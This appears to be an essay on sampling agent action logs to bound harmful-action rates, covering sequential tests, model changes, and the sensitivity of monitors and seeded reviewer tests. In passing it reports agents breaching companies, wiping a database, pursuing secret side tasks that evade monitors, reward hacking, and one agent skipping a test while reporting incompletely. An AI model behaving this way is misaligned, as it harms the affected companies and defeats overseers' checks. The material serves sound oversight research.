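The log grows ten-thousandfold from top to bottom, and the sample roughly triples.

*Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing* (McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues, 2007) compares auditing a fixed number of precincts with auditing a fixed percentage when 8% of precincts are miscounted. A random sample of 60 precincts has at least a 99% chance of including a miscounted one, however many precincts there are. A 10% audit covers only ten precincts in a district of 100 and has less than a 60% chance of including a miscounted one. In a district of 1,000, it covers 100 precincts, with little extra benefit over 60.

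### Catching one of a few harmful actions

Sometimes the company cares less about the rate than about a handful of serious acts, such as an agent copying customer data to an outside server. It then wants a high probability that the sample includes at least one of them, and that probability depends on the percentage of actions reviewed.

Let f be the sampling rate, the probability that any given action is drawn for review. One harmful action escapes with probability 1 − f, and D of them all escape with probability of about (1 − f)^D. Setting this equal to α gives

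f = 1 − α^(1/D)

*On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) gives nearly the same formula for 95% confidence, with exp(−3/D) in place of α^(1/D). Here too the result does not depend on the size of the log, but it is a percentage of actions to review rather than a fixed number.

| Harmful actions in the log | Sampling rate for a 95% chance of catching at least one | Reviews in a log of 10 million |
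|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9.5 million |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 3% | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |

If only one action is harmful, the chance that a random sample includes it equals the share of actions sampled. Company C in the first section, where one undetected action wiped a customer's database, would have had to review 95% of all actions to be 95% sure of seeing it.

The two kinds of calculation are equivalent. Aslam and colleagues note that swapping the sample size and the number of bad items doesn't change the hypergeometric probability. That explains why the last row above matches the 0.01% row in the first table. A rate of 0.01% means 1,000 harmful actions among ten million, and the company needs about 30,000 reviews either way.

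Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at large AI companies read less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. Reviewing a random 0.01% of actions could show that harmful actions are rare, but it would probably miss a small number of them. In a log of a billion actions, the sample would contain 100,000, and if all were clean, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful actions would be about 0.003%. But the log would have to contain about 30,000 harmful actions for the sample to have a 95% chance of including even one. If it contained ten deliberate acts of sabotage, that chance would be about 0.1%.

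### The Bayesian answer

Many readers would rather have a probability for the rate itself than a confidence level. Bayesian statistics gives that probability by combining the sample with a prior. Statisticians often use a *beta distribution* as the prior for a proportion because it works like the record of an earlier review, with each new clean action adding to its count of clean actions.

After 3,000 clean actions, four different priors lead to these results:

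| Prior | Rate that the true one is below with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely | 0.10% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for representing ignorance | 0.064% |
| Every rate equally likely, then 10,000 earlier clean actions | 0.023% |
| Every rate equally likely, then 4 harmful actions in an earlier 1,000 | 0.23% |

The first row matches the rule of three almost exactly. The second prior is also meant to express ignorance, but it lowers the limit by more than a third. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when an event has never occurred. It recommends putting real information into the prior because it is "better to be candid than conservative."

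That advice suits a company with a long record of similar agents. But a prior can determine the result almost entirely without anyone noticing. Suppose a company assumes a 50% chance that its agent never takes harmful actions, and otherwise treats every rate as equally likely. After only 19 clean actions, the calculation puts the probability of a perfect agent at 95%. The arithmetic is correct, but the result comes almost entirely from assuming that the agent could well be perfect and that an imperfect agent would probably take harmful actions often. An outsider can check 3,000 reviewed actions much more easily than assumptions like these, so a company that reports a Bayesian result should also state its prior and give the ordinary upper bound.

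### Rates too low to establish by testing

The table of sample sizes could be extended to ever lower rates. For a tolerated rate of one in a billion, reviewers would need to check three billion actions and find none harmful. Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft software, which was commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system designed to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours between failures. The first failure would take over a million years on average to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. Fixing bugs along the way does not help much. Butler and Finelli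 fitted a standard model of improving reliability to data from six programs and found that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to discover the last bug that had to be removed.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If an observer starts with no particular belief about the failure rate and then sees a system run for some time without failing, there is only a 50:50 chance that it will run for that long again without failing. Likewise, if every rate of harmful actions is equally likely beforehand, 3,000 clean actions by agents give about even odds that the next 3,000 will be clean. Agents that take ten million actions a month would take those next 3,000 in about 13 minutes.

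A stronger prior doesn't make the argument work. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that was tested for 1,000 hours and had to have an even chance of surviving a million. In one example, an observer could accept the system only if they already gave it a 46% chance of lasting the million hours before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points.

Butler and Finelli accepted that slow systems can be tested faster than they run in real life. A program that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing at a tenth of a second per input. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But other doubts then become more important, such as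 whether the program that judges the test results is right.

Agent logs contain plenty of actions to sample, but reading them is the bottleneck. An AI reviewer could read three million actions quickly, and the bound would then depend on how often that reviewer fails to recognise harm. A larger sample can make up for a reviewer that misses one harmful action in ten, but not for one that never recognises some type of harm.

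Another reply is that if disaster requires several unlikely things to go wrong together, testers can bound the probability of each one separately and multiply the bounds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each step of a four-step task. At 97.5% confidence, the chance that it passes all four in a row is at most about 0.006%. Testing the whole task directly would take about 61,000 failed runs to establish the same bound, instead of 40 short ones.

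The practical implications depend on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, it could make 169 attempts at individual steps and still have at most a 1% chance of finishing. If it keeps its progress, the same evidence supports that 1% limit for only ten attempts.

The multiplication also relies on the assumption that, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next step is no higher than it was in the test. These tests do not check that assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which one hidden factor makes every attempt succeed or every attempt fail, so passing two steps is as likely as passing one.

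Butler and Finelli had raised the same objection to running three separately written programs and letting them vote. If each program fails once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in a trillion, provided the failures are independent. But confirming that independence requires measuring a very low rate of joint failure. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Several monitors built on the same AI model are unlikely to fail more independently than those versions did.

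Other engineers concluded that software should have no numerical reliability requirements. The aviation guidance of the time called for good development practice and set no numerical requirement for software errors, because available methods did not give trustworthy results. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article, some people cited the infeasibility argument to defend that approach. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because good practice does not guarantee extreme reliability and there was little evidence of how much it helps. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can establish, although others often credited them with one, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system, the claim and the money available. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a compromise in IEC 61508, an international safety standard,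 which highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

The most practical response is to design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on proving an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred designers from assuming that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. A company can similarly cap what an agent is able to spend or delete. If the worst single action costs $500, a harmful-action rate of 0.01% may be tolerable, and 30,000 reviews can support the claim that the rate is no higher.

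### Bounds on whole agent runs

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses exact bounds of this kind to decide whether a company should change an agent already in service. It counts *episodes*, or complete runs, and an episode is harmful if the agent carried out an action that a written policy forbids. Counting whole runs avoids assuming that the actions within a run are independent, which they rarely are.

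The changes they study involve a *gate*, a rule that uses a monitor's score to let an action run, refuse it or stop the episode. In one experiment, they approved a new gate only if the 95% upper bound on the harmful share of episodes was at most 25% and the 95% lower bound on task success was at least 37%. Their log of 7,200 episodes came from a system that never refused an action, so it contained no evidence of what the agent would do after a refusal, and they could not decide on either of two proposed gates from the log alone. They then reran only the episodes that each gate would have interrupted, starting from saved states, and used the results to reject one gate and approve the other. Live trials supported both decisions, with harm in 28.8% of episodes under the rejected gate and 16.5% under the approved one.

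Another result shows how much a bound can depend on one field in the log. Data from 300 episodes were enough to certify that a gate which stops risky episodes would keep harm to at most 6.4%. Without the record of which step did the harm, the bound rose to 15.9%, because the log no longer showed whether the harm came before or after the stop. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, those bounds correspond to 12 and 37 harmful episodes out of 300, so removing the field raised the bound about as much as tripling the number of harmful episodes found would have.

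Their guarantees for reruns assume independent episodes, and the agents in the experiments were not trying to evade oversight.

Zhao and colleagues also give a minimum for the amount of testing, which applies equally to a log review. Let q be the true rate and q* the tolerated rate. Any test with risk limit α that passes an acceptable agent with probability 1 − β needs, on average, at least

kl(1 − β, α) / kl(q, q*)

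where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how easy it is to tell the two rates apart. With a 5% risk limit and a 90% chance of passing, the top line is about 2.38. The bottom line shrinks quickly as the true rate approaches the tolerated one. At a tolerated rate of 0.1%, the minimum is about 5,000 actions if the true rate is 0.02%, 15,500 if it is 0.05% and 110,000 if it is 0.08%. A company whose agents are only slightly better than its standard will therefore find it very expensive to prove that they meet it.

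## Reviewing week after week as agents and models change

The sample sizes so far are for one review of one log. Because agents keep working, a company will usually repeat the review, and each repetition is another chance for the sample to miss harmful actions by luck and give false assurance.

Suppose the true rate is exactly at a limit of 1%, and reviewers read a new random sample of 299 actions each week. Each sample has a 5% chance of being clean. The chance that none of the year's 52 samples is clean is 0.95^52, or about 7%, so the company has a 93% chance of giving at least one false assurance that year.

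The damage depends on how the company uses a clean week. If it publishes all 52 weekly results, readers can add up roughly 155 harmful actions in 15,548 reviews and see that the rate is about 1%. But if its policy is to give the agent access to the payment system after the first clean week and never reconsider, it has a 93% chance of mistakenly granting that access within the year.

A single growing sample has the same problem. If someone recalculates an ordinary 95% upper bound after every action and continues indefinitely, the bound will eventually fall below the true rate.

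### A running score

A *sequential test* lets reviewers check the result as often as they like. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. To test the hypothesis that the rate is at least 1% against the alternative that it is 0.1%, reviewers start with a score of 1. After each review they multiply it by the probability of the result at 0.1%, divided by its probability at 1%:

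- a clean action multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009;
- a harmful action multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

The company gives assurance when the score reaches 20, which is 1/α for a 5% risk limit. This takes 332 clean reviews, because the score is only 19.995 after 331. Finding one harmful action, whether early or late, divides the score by ten and raises the total number of clean reviews needed to 586.

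| Harmful actions found | Clean reviews needed | Total reviews | Fixed sample that allows this many findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 332 | 332 | 299 |
| 1 | 586 | 587 | 473 |
| 2 | 840 | 842 | 628 |

The fixed samples are smaller, but with the running score the company doesn't have to choose a row in advance and can continue reviewing after a finding. If the true rate is 0.1%, the score reaches 20 after about 445 reviews on average, whereas a fixed sample of 299 would fail 26% of the time.

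The score may also never reach 20, even when the agent is well within the 1% limit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) applies the same test to AI agents and gives a formula for the highest true rate at which the test is certain to provide assurance eventually. Here that rate is 0.39%. Above it, the occasional tenfold drops outweigh the small gains. At a true rate of 0.5%, the score has only about an even chance of ever reaching 20.

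### Why constant checking is safe

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1

The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays a fair game and can't go into debt. If the gambler had more than a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, they could plan to quit at $20 and end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. In general, the probability that such a score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result called *Ville's inequality*. This holds even if reviewers check the score after every action and stop or continue for any reason. If the true rate is above 1%, the game is unfavourable and a false assurance is even less likely.

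The first row of the table needs 33 extra reviews because the gambler keeps some money back on each bet. A gambler who staked everything on each action being clean would reach $20 after 299 clean actions, the same number as in the fixed sample, but would lose everything at the first harmful one. Keeping a tenth back makes the money grow more slowly, but leaves the gambler with a tenth of the total after a harmful action is found.

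### What election auditors built on it

Most risk-limiting audit methods since about 2009 allow this kind of continuous checking, according to *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021). Auditors usually report an *anytime P-value*, which is one divided by the score, and stop when it falls to the risk limit.

The most widely tried of these methods, BRAVO, requires sampling with replacement. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2023) removes that requirement and replaces the fixed alternative, 0.1% in the example above, with an estimate that auditors update from the items they have already checked. This helps when a score gets stuck. For an agent with a true rate of 0.5%, a score with 0.5% as its alternative would reach 20 after about 1,940 reviews on average. The estimate for each draw must not use the result of that draw. A poor estimate makes the audit take longer, but the risk limit still holds. *Adaptively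 Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) extends ALPHA to elections in which voters rank the candidates.

Waudby-Smith and his co-authors turned the scores into *confidence sequences*. An ordinary 95% upper bound has a 95% probability of being correct at one sample size, fixed beforehand. A confidence sequence gives a new bound after every review, with a 95% probability that all the bounds are correct. To calculate these bounds, auditors keep a separate score for every possible rate and rule out each rate whose score reaches 20.

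If reviewers of agent logs do this and set each alternative at a tenth of the rate under test, the upper bound after n reviews is about 3.33/n with no findings, 5.89/n with one and 8.45/n with two. The bounds for a fixed sample were 3.00/n, 4.74/n and 6.30/n. After 3,000 clean reviews, constant checking raises the bound only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

Auditors can also keep sampling after confirming the result, because further draws do not raise the risk. Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate the method with hand-counted results from Canada's 2019 election. In the district of Waterloo, where the Liberals received 31,085 of 63,708 votes, a simulated audit confirmed their win after about 160 ballots.

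### Dividing the risk among planned reviews

A running score tests one claim about one rate. A company that makes a separate claim about each week's log makes 52 claims a year, and the chance that at least one is wrong grows with each claim, even if each week has its own running score. *Error spending* limits this total chance by dividing the risk limit among the planned reviews.

In 2008, Stark offered two ways to do this. If auditors know the number of stages in advance, they can divide the risk equally. For 52 weekly reviews, each gets a risk limit of about 0.096%, and the clean sample needed to rule out a 1% rate grows from 299 actions to 692. The chance of even one false assurance in the year is then at most 5%. If auditors don't know the number of stages, they can use the audit procedure's halving thresholds (α/2, α/4 and so on), which suit an election audit because it often ends after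 a round or two. For weekly reviews, the clean sample needed grows quickly, from 368 actions in the first week to 988 in the tenth and 3,885 in the last week of the year.

A company that only wants to track the rate can use ordinary weekly bounds and accept that about one in 20 will be too low. Error spending matters when a single false assurance would have serious consequences, for example because it leads the company to remove a safeguard.

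### When the rate itself changes

The rate of harmful actions by agents may change whenever the company installs a new model, adds a tool or assigns a new kind of task.

A running score that continues through such a change can be badly misleading. Suppose an agent's first 300 reviewed actions are all clean, which brings the score to 15.1, and the company then switches to a model with a harmful-action rate of 3%, three times the limit. Another 32 clean reviews in a row would bring the score to 20, and the new model has a 38% chance of producing them, well above the intended risk limit of 5%.

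The mathematics is still correct. Singh shows that the test doesn't need the actions to be independent, as long as the rate stays at or above the limit throughout. In this example, the rate was below the limit for the first 300 reviews. The company has correctly rejected the claim that the rate was at least 1% all along, but it wanted to know the new model's rate.

Logs from an old model may reveal very little about a new one. In the *AGENT-RISK* experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that a new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, while the old model reproduced all of them when given the same inputs and random seeds. The new model may have been just as safe, but the old log could not show whether it was, and they did not estimate the new model's rate of harm.

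The rate can also change while the model stays the same. In another experiment, an agent that took over a workspace from a previous agent broke the policy in 11.5% of runs, compared with 17.8% when it started from a clean workspace. A supplier can also update the model behind a fixed name without the company's knowledge. Zhao and colleagues warn that after an undeclared change like this, logged steps no longer represent what the agent will do next.

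A company can restart the count at each change, use a moving window such as the last four weeks, or bound the average over a whole period. Suppose it reviews 300 random actions a week for a year, traffic is steady, every reviewed action is clean, and a new model arrives at the start of the final week. Ordinary 95% bounds at the end of the year are:

| Method | Clean reviews counted | Upper bound | What the bound applies to |
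|---|---|---|---|
| Restart at the change | 300 | 1.0% | The new model's week |
| Four-week window | 1,200 | 0.25% | The average over four weeks |
| Whole year | 15,600 | 0.019% | The average over the year |

The yearly figure is over 50 times lower than the one-week figure, but it is no more informative about the new model. If all the year's harmful actions happened in the last week, an average of 0.019% over 52 weeks would mean a rate of about 1% in that week. Likewise, a four-week average of 0.25% would mean a rate of 1% in the last week if all the harmful actions happened then. Without an assumption about how much the rate can change, only the last week's 300 reviews can bound that week's rate.

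Restarting is the best choice when the company knows the date of a change and wants to decide whether to keep the new model. But at 300 reviews a week, ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes ten clean weeks, so a company that changes models every month would never rule it out. Each restart also adds another chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below the limit. If a company uses 12 models in a year, all with rates exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false assurance is 46% unless the company divides the allowed risk of error among them.

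A moving window can be used without knowing when a change happened, so it helps with changes that nobody announced. But it reacts slowly, because a week after a change, three quarters of a four-week window still predates it. Checking a new window every week is also repeated testing.

The yearly average describes what the agents did over the whole year, so it doesn't require assuming that the rate is stable. It is suitable for an annual report or an insurance claim, but not for a decision about today's model. The company has to wait until the end of the year for it. The version of the confidence sequence in *RiLACS* doesn't make it available earlier, because auditors must draw at random from the complete list from the start.

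### Watching for a rise

Reviewers can also reverse the score to look for signs that the rate has gone up. Each harmful action now multiplies the score by 10, each clean one multiplies it by about 0.991, and a score of 20 raises an alarm. After 1,000 clean reviews the score would be about 0.0001, and reviewers would have to find six harmful actions in quick succession to raise the alarm. Quality-control engineers prevent this delay by never letting the score fall below 1.

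With that rule, two harmful actions trigger the alarm if reviewers see no more than 177 clean ones between them. If the rate jumps to 3%, the alarm comes after about 67 reviews on average. If it stays at 0.1%, a false alarm comes roughly every 7,000 reviews, so the company should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the rate has risen.

Singh tested a related monitor that permanently stops the agent when it raises an alarm. In 48 simulated deployments of a banking agent under outside attack, the monitor reduced security violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, and it raised no alarms in 48 comparison runs without the attack. Part of the reduction came from stopping work, because the monitored agents carried out only 12.21 tasks on average, but violations per completed task also fell, from 0.50 to 0.31. The monitor received the outcome of each task immediately,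 which reviewers of real logs usually don't.

### The delay before anyone knows

A harmful action can't affect the score until someone has reviewed it. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest break-in during Anthropic's cybersecurity test runs happened in April 2026, but the company began its review only on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic had identified all three cases by July 24 and told the affected organisations on July 27, so nearly all of the delay came before the review began. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

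Regular sampling limits this wait. If a company closes the log at the end of each month and takes a week to review it, reviewers judge any sampled action within about 37 days. Weekly logs with a two-day review cut that to nine days. But a smaller log needs almost as large a sample, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 clean actions every week instead of every month, and reviewers have more than four times as much to read.

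Companies could watch faster signals in the meantime, such as which tools the agents use or how the monitors' scores are distributed. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this idea on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days before anyone learned which were fraudulent. The signals revealed every simulated change in the kind of transaction coming in, but missed changes in which ones were fraudulent when the transactions looked the same. Signals from agent logs probably have the same limitation. Tool calls would show a shift from writing reports to editing databases, but they might not show that a new model was making the same calls for worse reasons.

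A bound from last month's log applies today only with an assumption about how much the rate of undetected harmful actions has changed since then. If the company can defend the claim that the rate has at most doubled, a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.2%. If it has changed the model and can't defend any such claim, it has to rely on reviews of the new model's actions.

The company can limit the damage while it waits for those reviews by giving the new model only a small share of the work. Suppose the company's agents take a million actions a month and the new model has a harmful-action rate of 3%. The new model would take 30,000 harmful actions in its first month if it handled all the work, but only about 300 if it handled 1% of the work until it passed its own review.

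## Reviewers and monitors that miss harmful actions

The bounds so far assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they examine, but in practice they miss some. *Sensitivity*, written s, is the probability that a reviewer recognises a harmful action that they examine.

If a fraction p of the actions are harmful, a randomly drawn action leads to a finding with probability p × s, because the action has to be harmful and the reviewer has to notice. The probability of n reviews without a finding is (1 − ps)^n. At 95% confidence, a sample with no findings therefore limits the product ps to about 3/n, and dividing by s gives the bound on the rate itself:

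upper bound ≈ 3/(n·s)

| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 3,000 reviews with no findings | Reviews needed to rule out 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 80% | 0.125% | 3,750 |
| 50% | 0.20% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 300,000 |
| 0% | None | No number is enough |

A reviewer with 80% sensitivity misses one in five of the harmful actions they review, and reviewing 25% more actions makes up for this. If sensitivity is zero, no sample size helps, because the reviewer can't recognise harm and reports every sample as clean.

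The s in the formula is the average sensitivity over all the harmful actions in the log, so it can be high even when reviewers miss every action of one kind. Reviewers with no training in cryptography, for example, might recognise every disabled test but miss every weakened encryption key. A sample with no findings would then limit the rate of disabled tests but not the rate of weakened keys. A company that worries about both has to measure sensitivity separately for each.

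### Measuring sensitivity with seeded tests

Suppose a company secretly places five known harmful examples among the sampled actions, and the reviewers catch four. The obvious estimate of s is 80%, but five examples are very few. The 97.5% lower bound is the value of s at which reviewers would catch four or more out of five only 2.5% of the time:

5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵ = 0.025

The solution is s ≈ 0.28, so the seeded test rules out only sensitivities below about 28%.

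The company now has two estimates, and either could be wrong by bad luck. To keep the overall risk at 5%, it can allow 2.5% for each. At 97.5% confidence, the 3/n for a clean sample becomes 3.69/n, since −ln(0.025) = 3.69. Dividing by the lower bound on s gives

3.69 / (n × 0.284) ≈ 13/n

After 3,000 reviews with no findings, the upper bound is 0.43% instead of 0.10%. More seeds reduce it:

| Seeds | Overall 95% bound if reviewers catch 80% | Overall 95% bound if reviewers catch all |
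|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.0/n | 7.7/n |
| 20 | 6.5/n | 4.4/n |
| 100 | 5.2/n | 3.8/n |
| 1,000 | 4.8/n | 3.7/n |

With an equal split of the risk, the bound can't fall below 3.69/n. A company that expects its reviewers to do well can allot less of the risk to the seeded test, as long as it decides this beforehand. If it allots 0.5% to the seeded test and 4.5% to the sample, and reviewers catch 100 out of 100 seeds, the bound is about 3.3/n. With 0.1% and 4.9%, catching 250 out of 250 gives 3.1/n. If reviewers miss a fifth of harmful actions, the bound can't fall below 3.75/n, however many seeds the company uses.

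Adding seeded harmful actions takes little work compared with the reviews it saves. If reviewers catch 80% of the seeds, using 100 seeds instead of five cuts the sample needed to rule out a harmful-action rate of 0.1% from about 13,000 actions to 5,200.

### Published detection rates of monitors

If a monitor examines the sampled actions, its detection rate is part of s. Anthropic tested one of its monitors for Claude Mythos Preview on several sets of harmful transcripts. The current version of the monitor reasons before giving a verdict, which an early version did not do.

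| Test set | Early version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Transcripts that staff made in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| SHADE-Arena, where agents attempt a secret side task | 94% | 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, where Mythos Preview completed a secret side task | 70% | 93% |
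| MonitorBench Hard, a set of 20 difficult cases | 90% | 87% |
| The same 20 cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless work | 68% | 63% |
| The same 20 cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |

The last three rows matter because long trajectories are common. The current version caught 87% of the difficult cases on their own, but fewer than a third when harmless work surrounded them. Anthropic considers the last row less representative of its own setup, where the monitor runs many times within one transcript. On a set that combined the first three rows, the current version still caught 87% of cases when 400,000 harmless tokens came before them. Even so, a company that tests its monitor on short transcripts can't assume the same sensitivity for long ones, so it should place its seeds in trajectories as long as those its agents produce.

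Both versions caught about 0% of attacks that used the strongest strategy a human tester devised. If an agent knew such a strategy, dividing by the monitor's sensitivity would give no useful bound.

Sensitivity also varies with the kind of behaviour. Another Anthropic monitor is meant to detect *reward hacks*, shortcuts that let a model score highly in training without doing the task properly. In one test, about 90% of the reward hacks triggered it often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue. The rest did not, so a larger sample would add little for those kinds of behaviour.

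A second stage discards 95% of the main monitor's flags and summarises the most worrying ones for researchers. Anthropic tested this stage by adding the five transcripts from the internal exercise to a day's traffic, and four came through. As in the example above, this result rules out only sensitivities below about 28%. The company also changes the filters regularly without measuring how many harmful transcripts the new ones discard.

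When a harmful action is detected only if several stages of review each flag it, the overall sensitivity is the product of the shares of harmful actions that each stage flags among those it receives. If the monitor catches 87% of harmful actions, the second stage keeps 80% of those and a person recognises 90% of what remains, the overall sensitivity is about 63%. The company needs to run a seeded test of each stage or of the whole chain.

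### Rare harm is easier to miss

People's sensitivity depends partly on how often they find anything. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images miss targets more often when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, miss rates rose from 10% to as much as 30–40% when researchers changed only how often a target appeared.

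Experts can also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set of cases where it was common.

Agent logs may contain harm that is rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). A tolerated rate of 0.1% is in that lowest range. If reviewers of agent logs also spotted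 only 27% of harmful actions, 3,000 reviews with no findings would give an upper bound of 0.37%.

Reading a trajectory differs from glancing at a picture of a suitcase, so the 27% is a reason for caution, not an estimate for trajectory review. The size of the laboratory effect is also uncertain. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Few of the studies used targets rarer than 1%.

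Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found that people distinguished targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but needed more evidence before reporting one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses to drifting attention. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. This last result is a reason to let reviewers of agent logs change their verdicts, which takes little effort to allow.

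Other remedies have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, and only one helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also produced more false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried spreading the extra targets through the task, as a company would spread seeds through a sample. They added 50 searches with known targets to 250 ordinary ones, and people then found more of the ordinary targets. In a second experiment, people looked for two letters, and those who saw only one of them in the added searches got better at finding that letter but not the other. Seeded tests could therefore make reviewers more alert, but perhaps only to kinds of harm that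 resemble the seeds.

This also affects how a company should measure sensitivity. If it adds 100 seeds to a sample of 3,000 actions, about 3% of what the reviewers see is harmful, compared with 0.1% at the tolerated rate. That is fine if the bound comes from the same sample, because the reviewers are equally alert to everything in it. A separate test in which half the examples are harmful would probably overstate how well they do in their normal work.

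### Testing the human reviewers

Developers have published much more about the sensitivity of their monitors than of their reviewers. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research knew of no public test of the people who review what monitors flag. Anthropic had said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

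They propose measuring the miss rate with flaws planted throughout the agents' activity, which would fill this gap. They point out that US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions, and only the tester knows the test samples' results in advance.

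According to Becker and colleagues, airport screeners learn immediately when they have spotted a fictitious weapon, and those whose monthly performance falls below a standard must take remedial training.

A company that wants to bound the rate of harmful actions also needs to put seeds in the random sample. If it plants them only in general traffic, reviewers will usually see them only after a monitor has flagged them. Reviewers expect to find something in a flagged action, so the results may not apply to unflagged actions drawn at random.

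### When seeds are easier than real harm

Even a large seeded test gives the wrong s if reviewers recognise seeds more easily than real harm. This is likely because seed writers can only include kinds of harm they have thought of. They also tend to choose clear cases, because a seed needs an answer that everyone accepts. In the billing example from the first section, an obvious seed would be an agent that deletes all 212 tests. The agent in the example skipped one test and made a true but incomplete report, which is much easier to overlook.

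Anthropic's results are consistent with this concern, though the numbers are small. The current monitor caught every artificial transcript of dangerous behaviour but only five of the seven internal ones. The early version caught 92% of the artificial transcripts and six of the seven internal ones, so the drop from six to five could be chance. Past incidents are also an imperfect test, because a company only has records of the ones somebody noticed.

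Reviewers may also realise they are looking at a test. A planted action might mention a project that doesn't exist, or be the only action that day with no follow-up work. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests plausibly overstate detection because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

A company can make seeds more realistic by creating them from ordinary trajectories with as few changes as possible. It can then ask people who did not write the seeds to pick them out from genuine records. If these people do no better than chance, reviewers are unlikely to be spotting the seeds by style, although the seeds may still be too easy to catch.

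A statistical confidence level can't account for this kind of error. If reviewers catch 95% of a very large number of seeds but only 60% of real harmful actions, the company will calculate a bound of about 3.2/n when the correct figure is 5/n. The company should also publish the bound for a few lower values of s, so readers can see how much the bound depends on the seeds being realistic.

### Adding a second reviewer

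A common response to misses is to have two people examine every item. If each has a sensitivity of 80% and their misses are independent, both miss a harmful action with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so together they catch 96%. If they always miss the same actions, they still catch only 80%. For two equally good reviewers, the general formula is

probability that both miss = (1 − s)² + ρ·s(1 − s)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. At a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers at 80% catch 88%.

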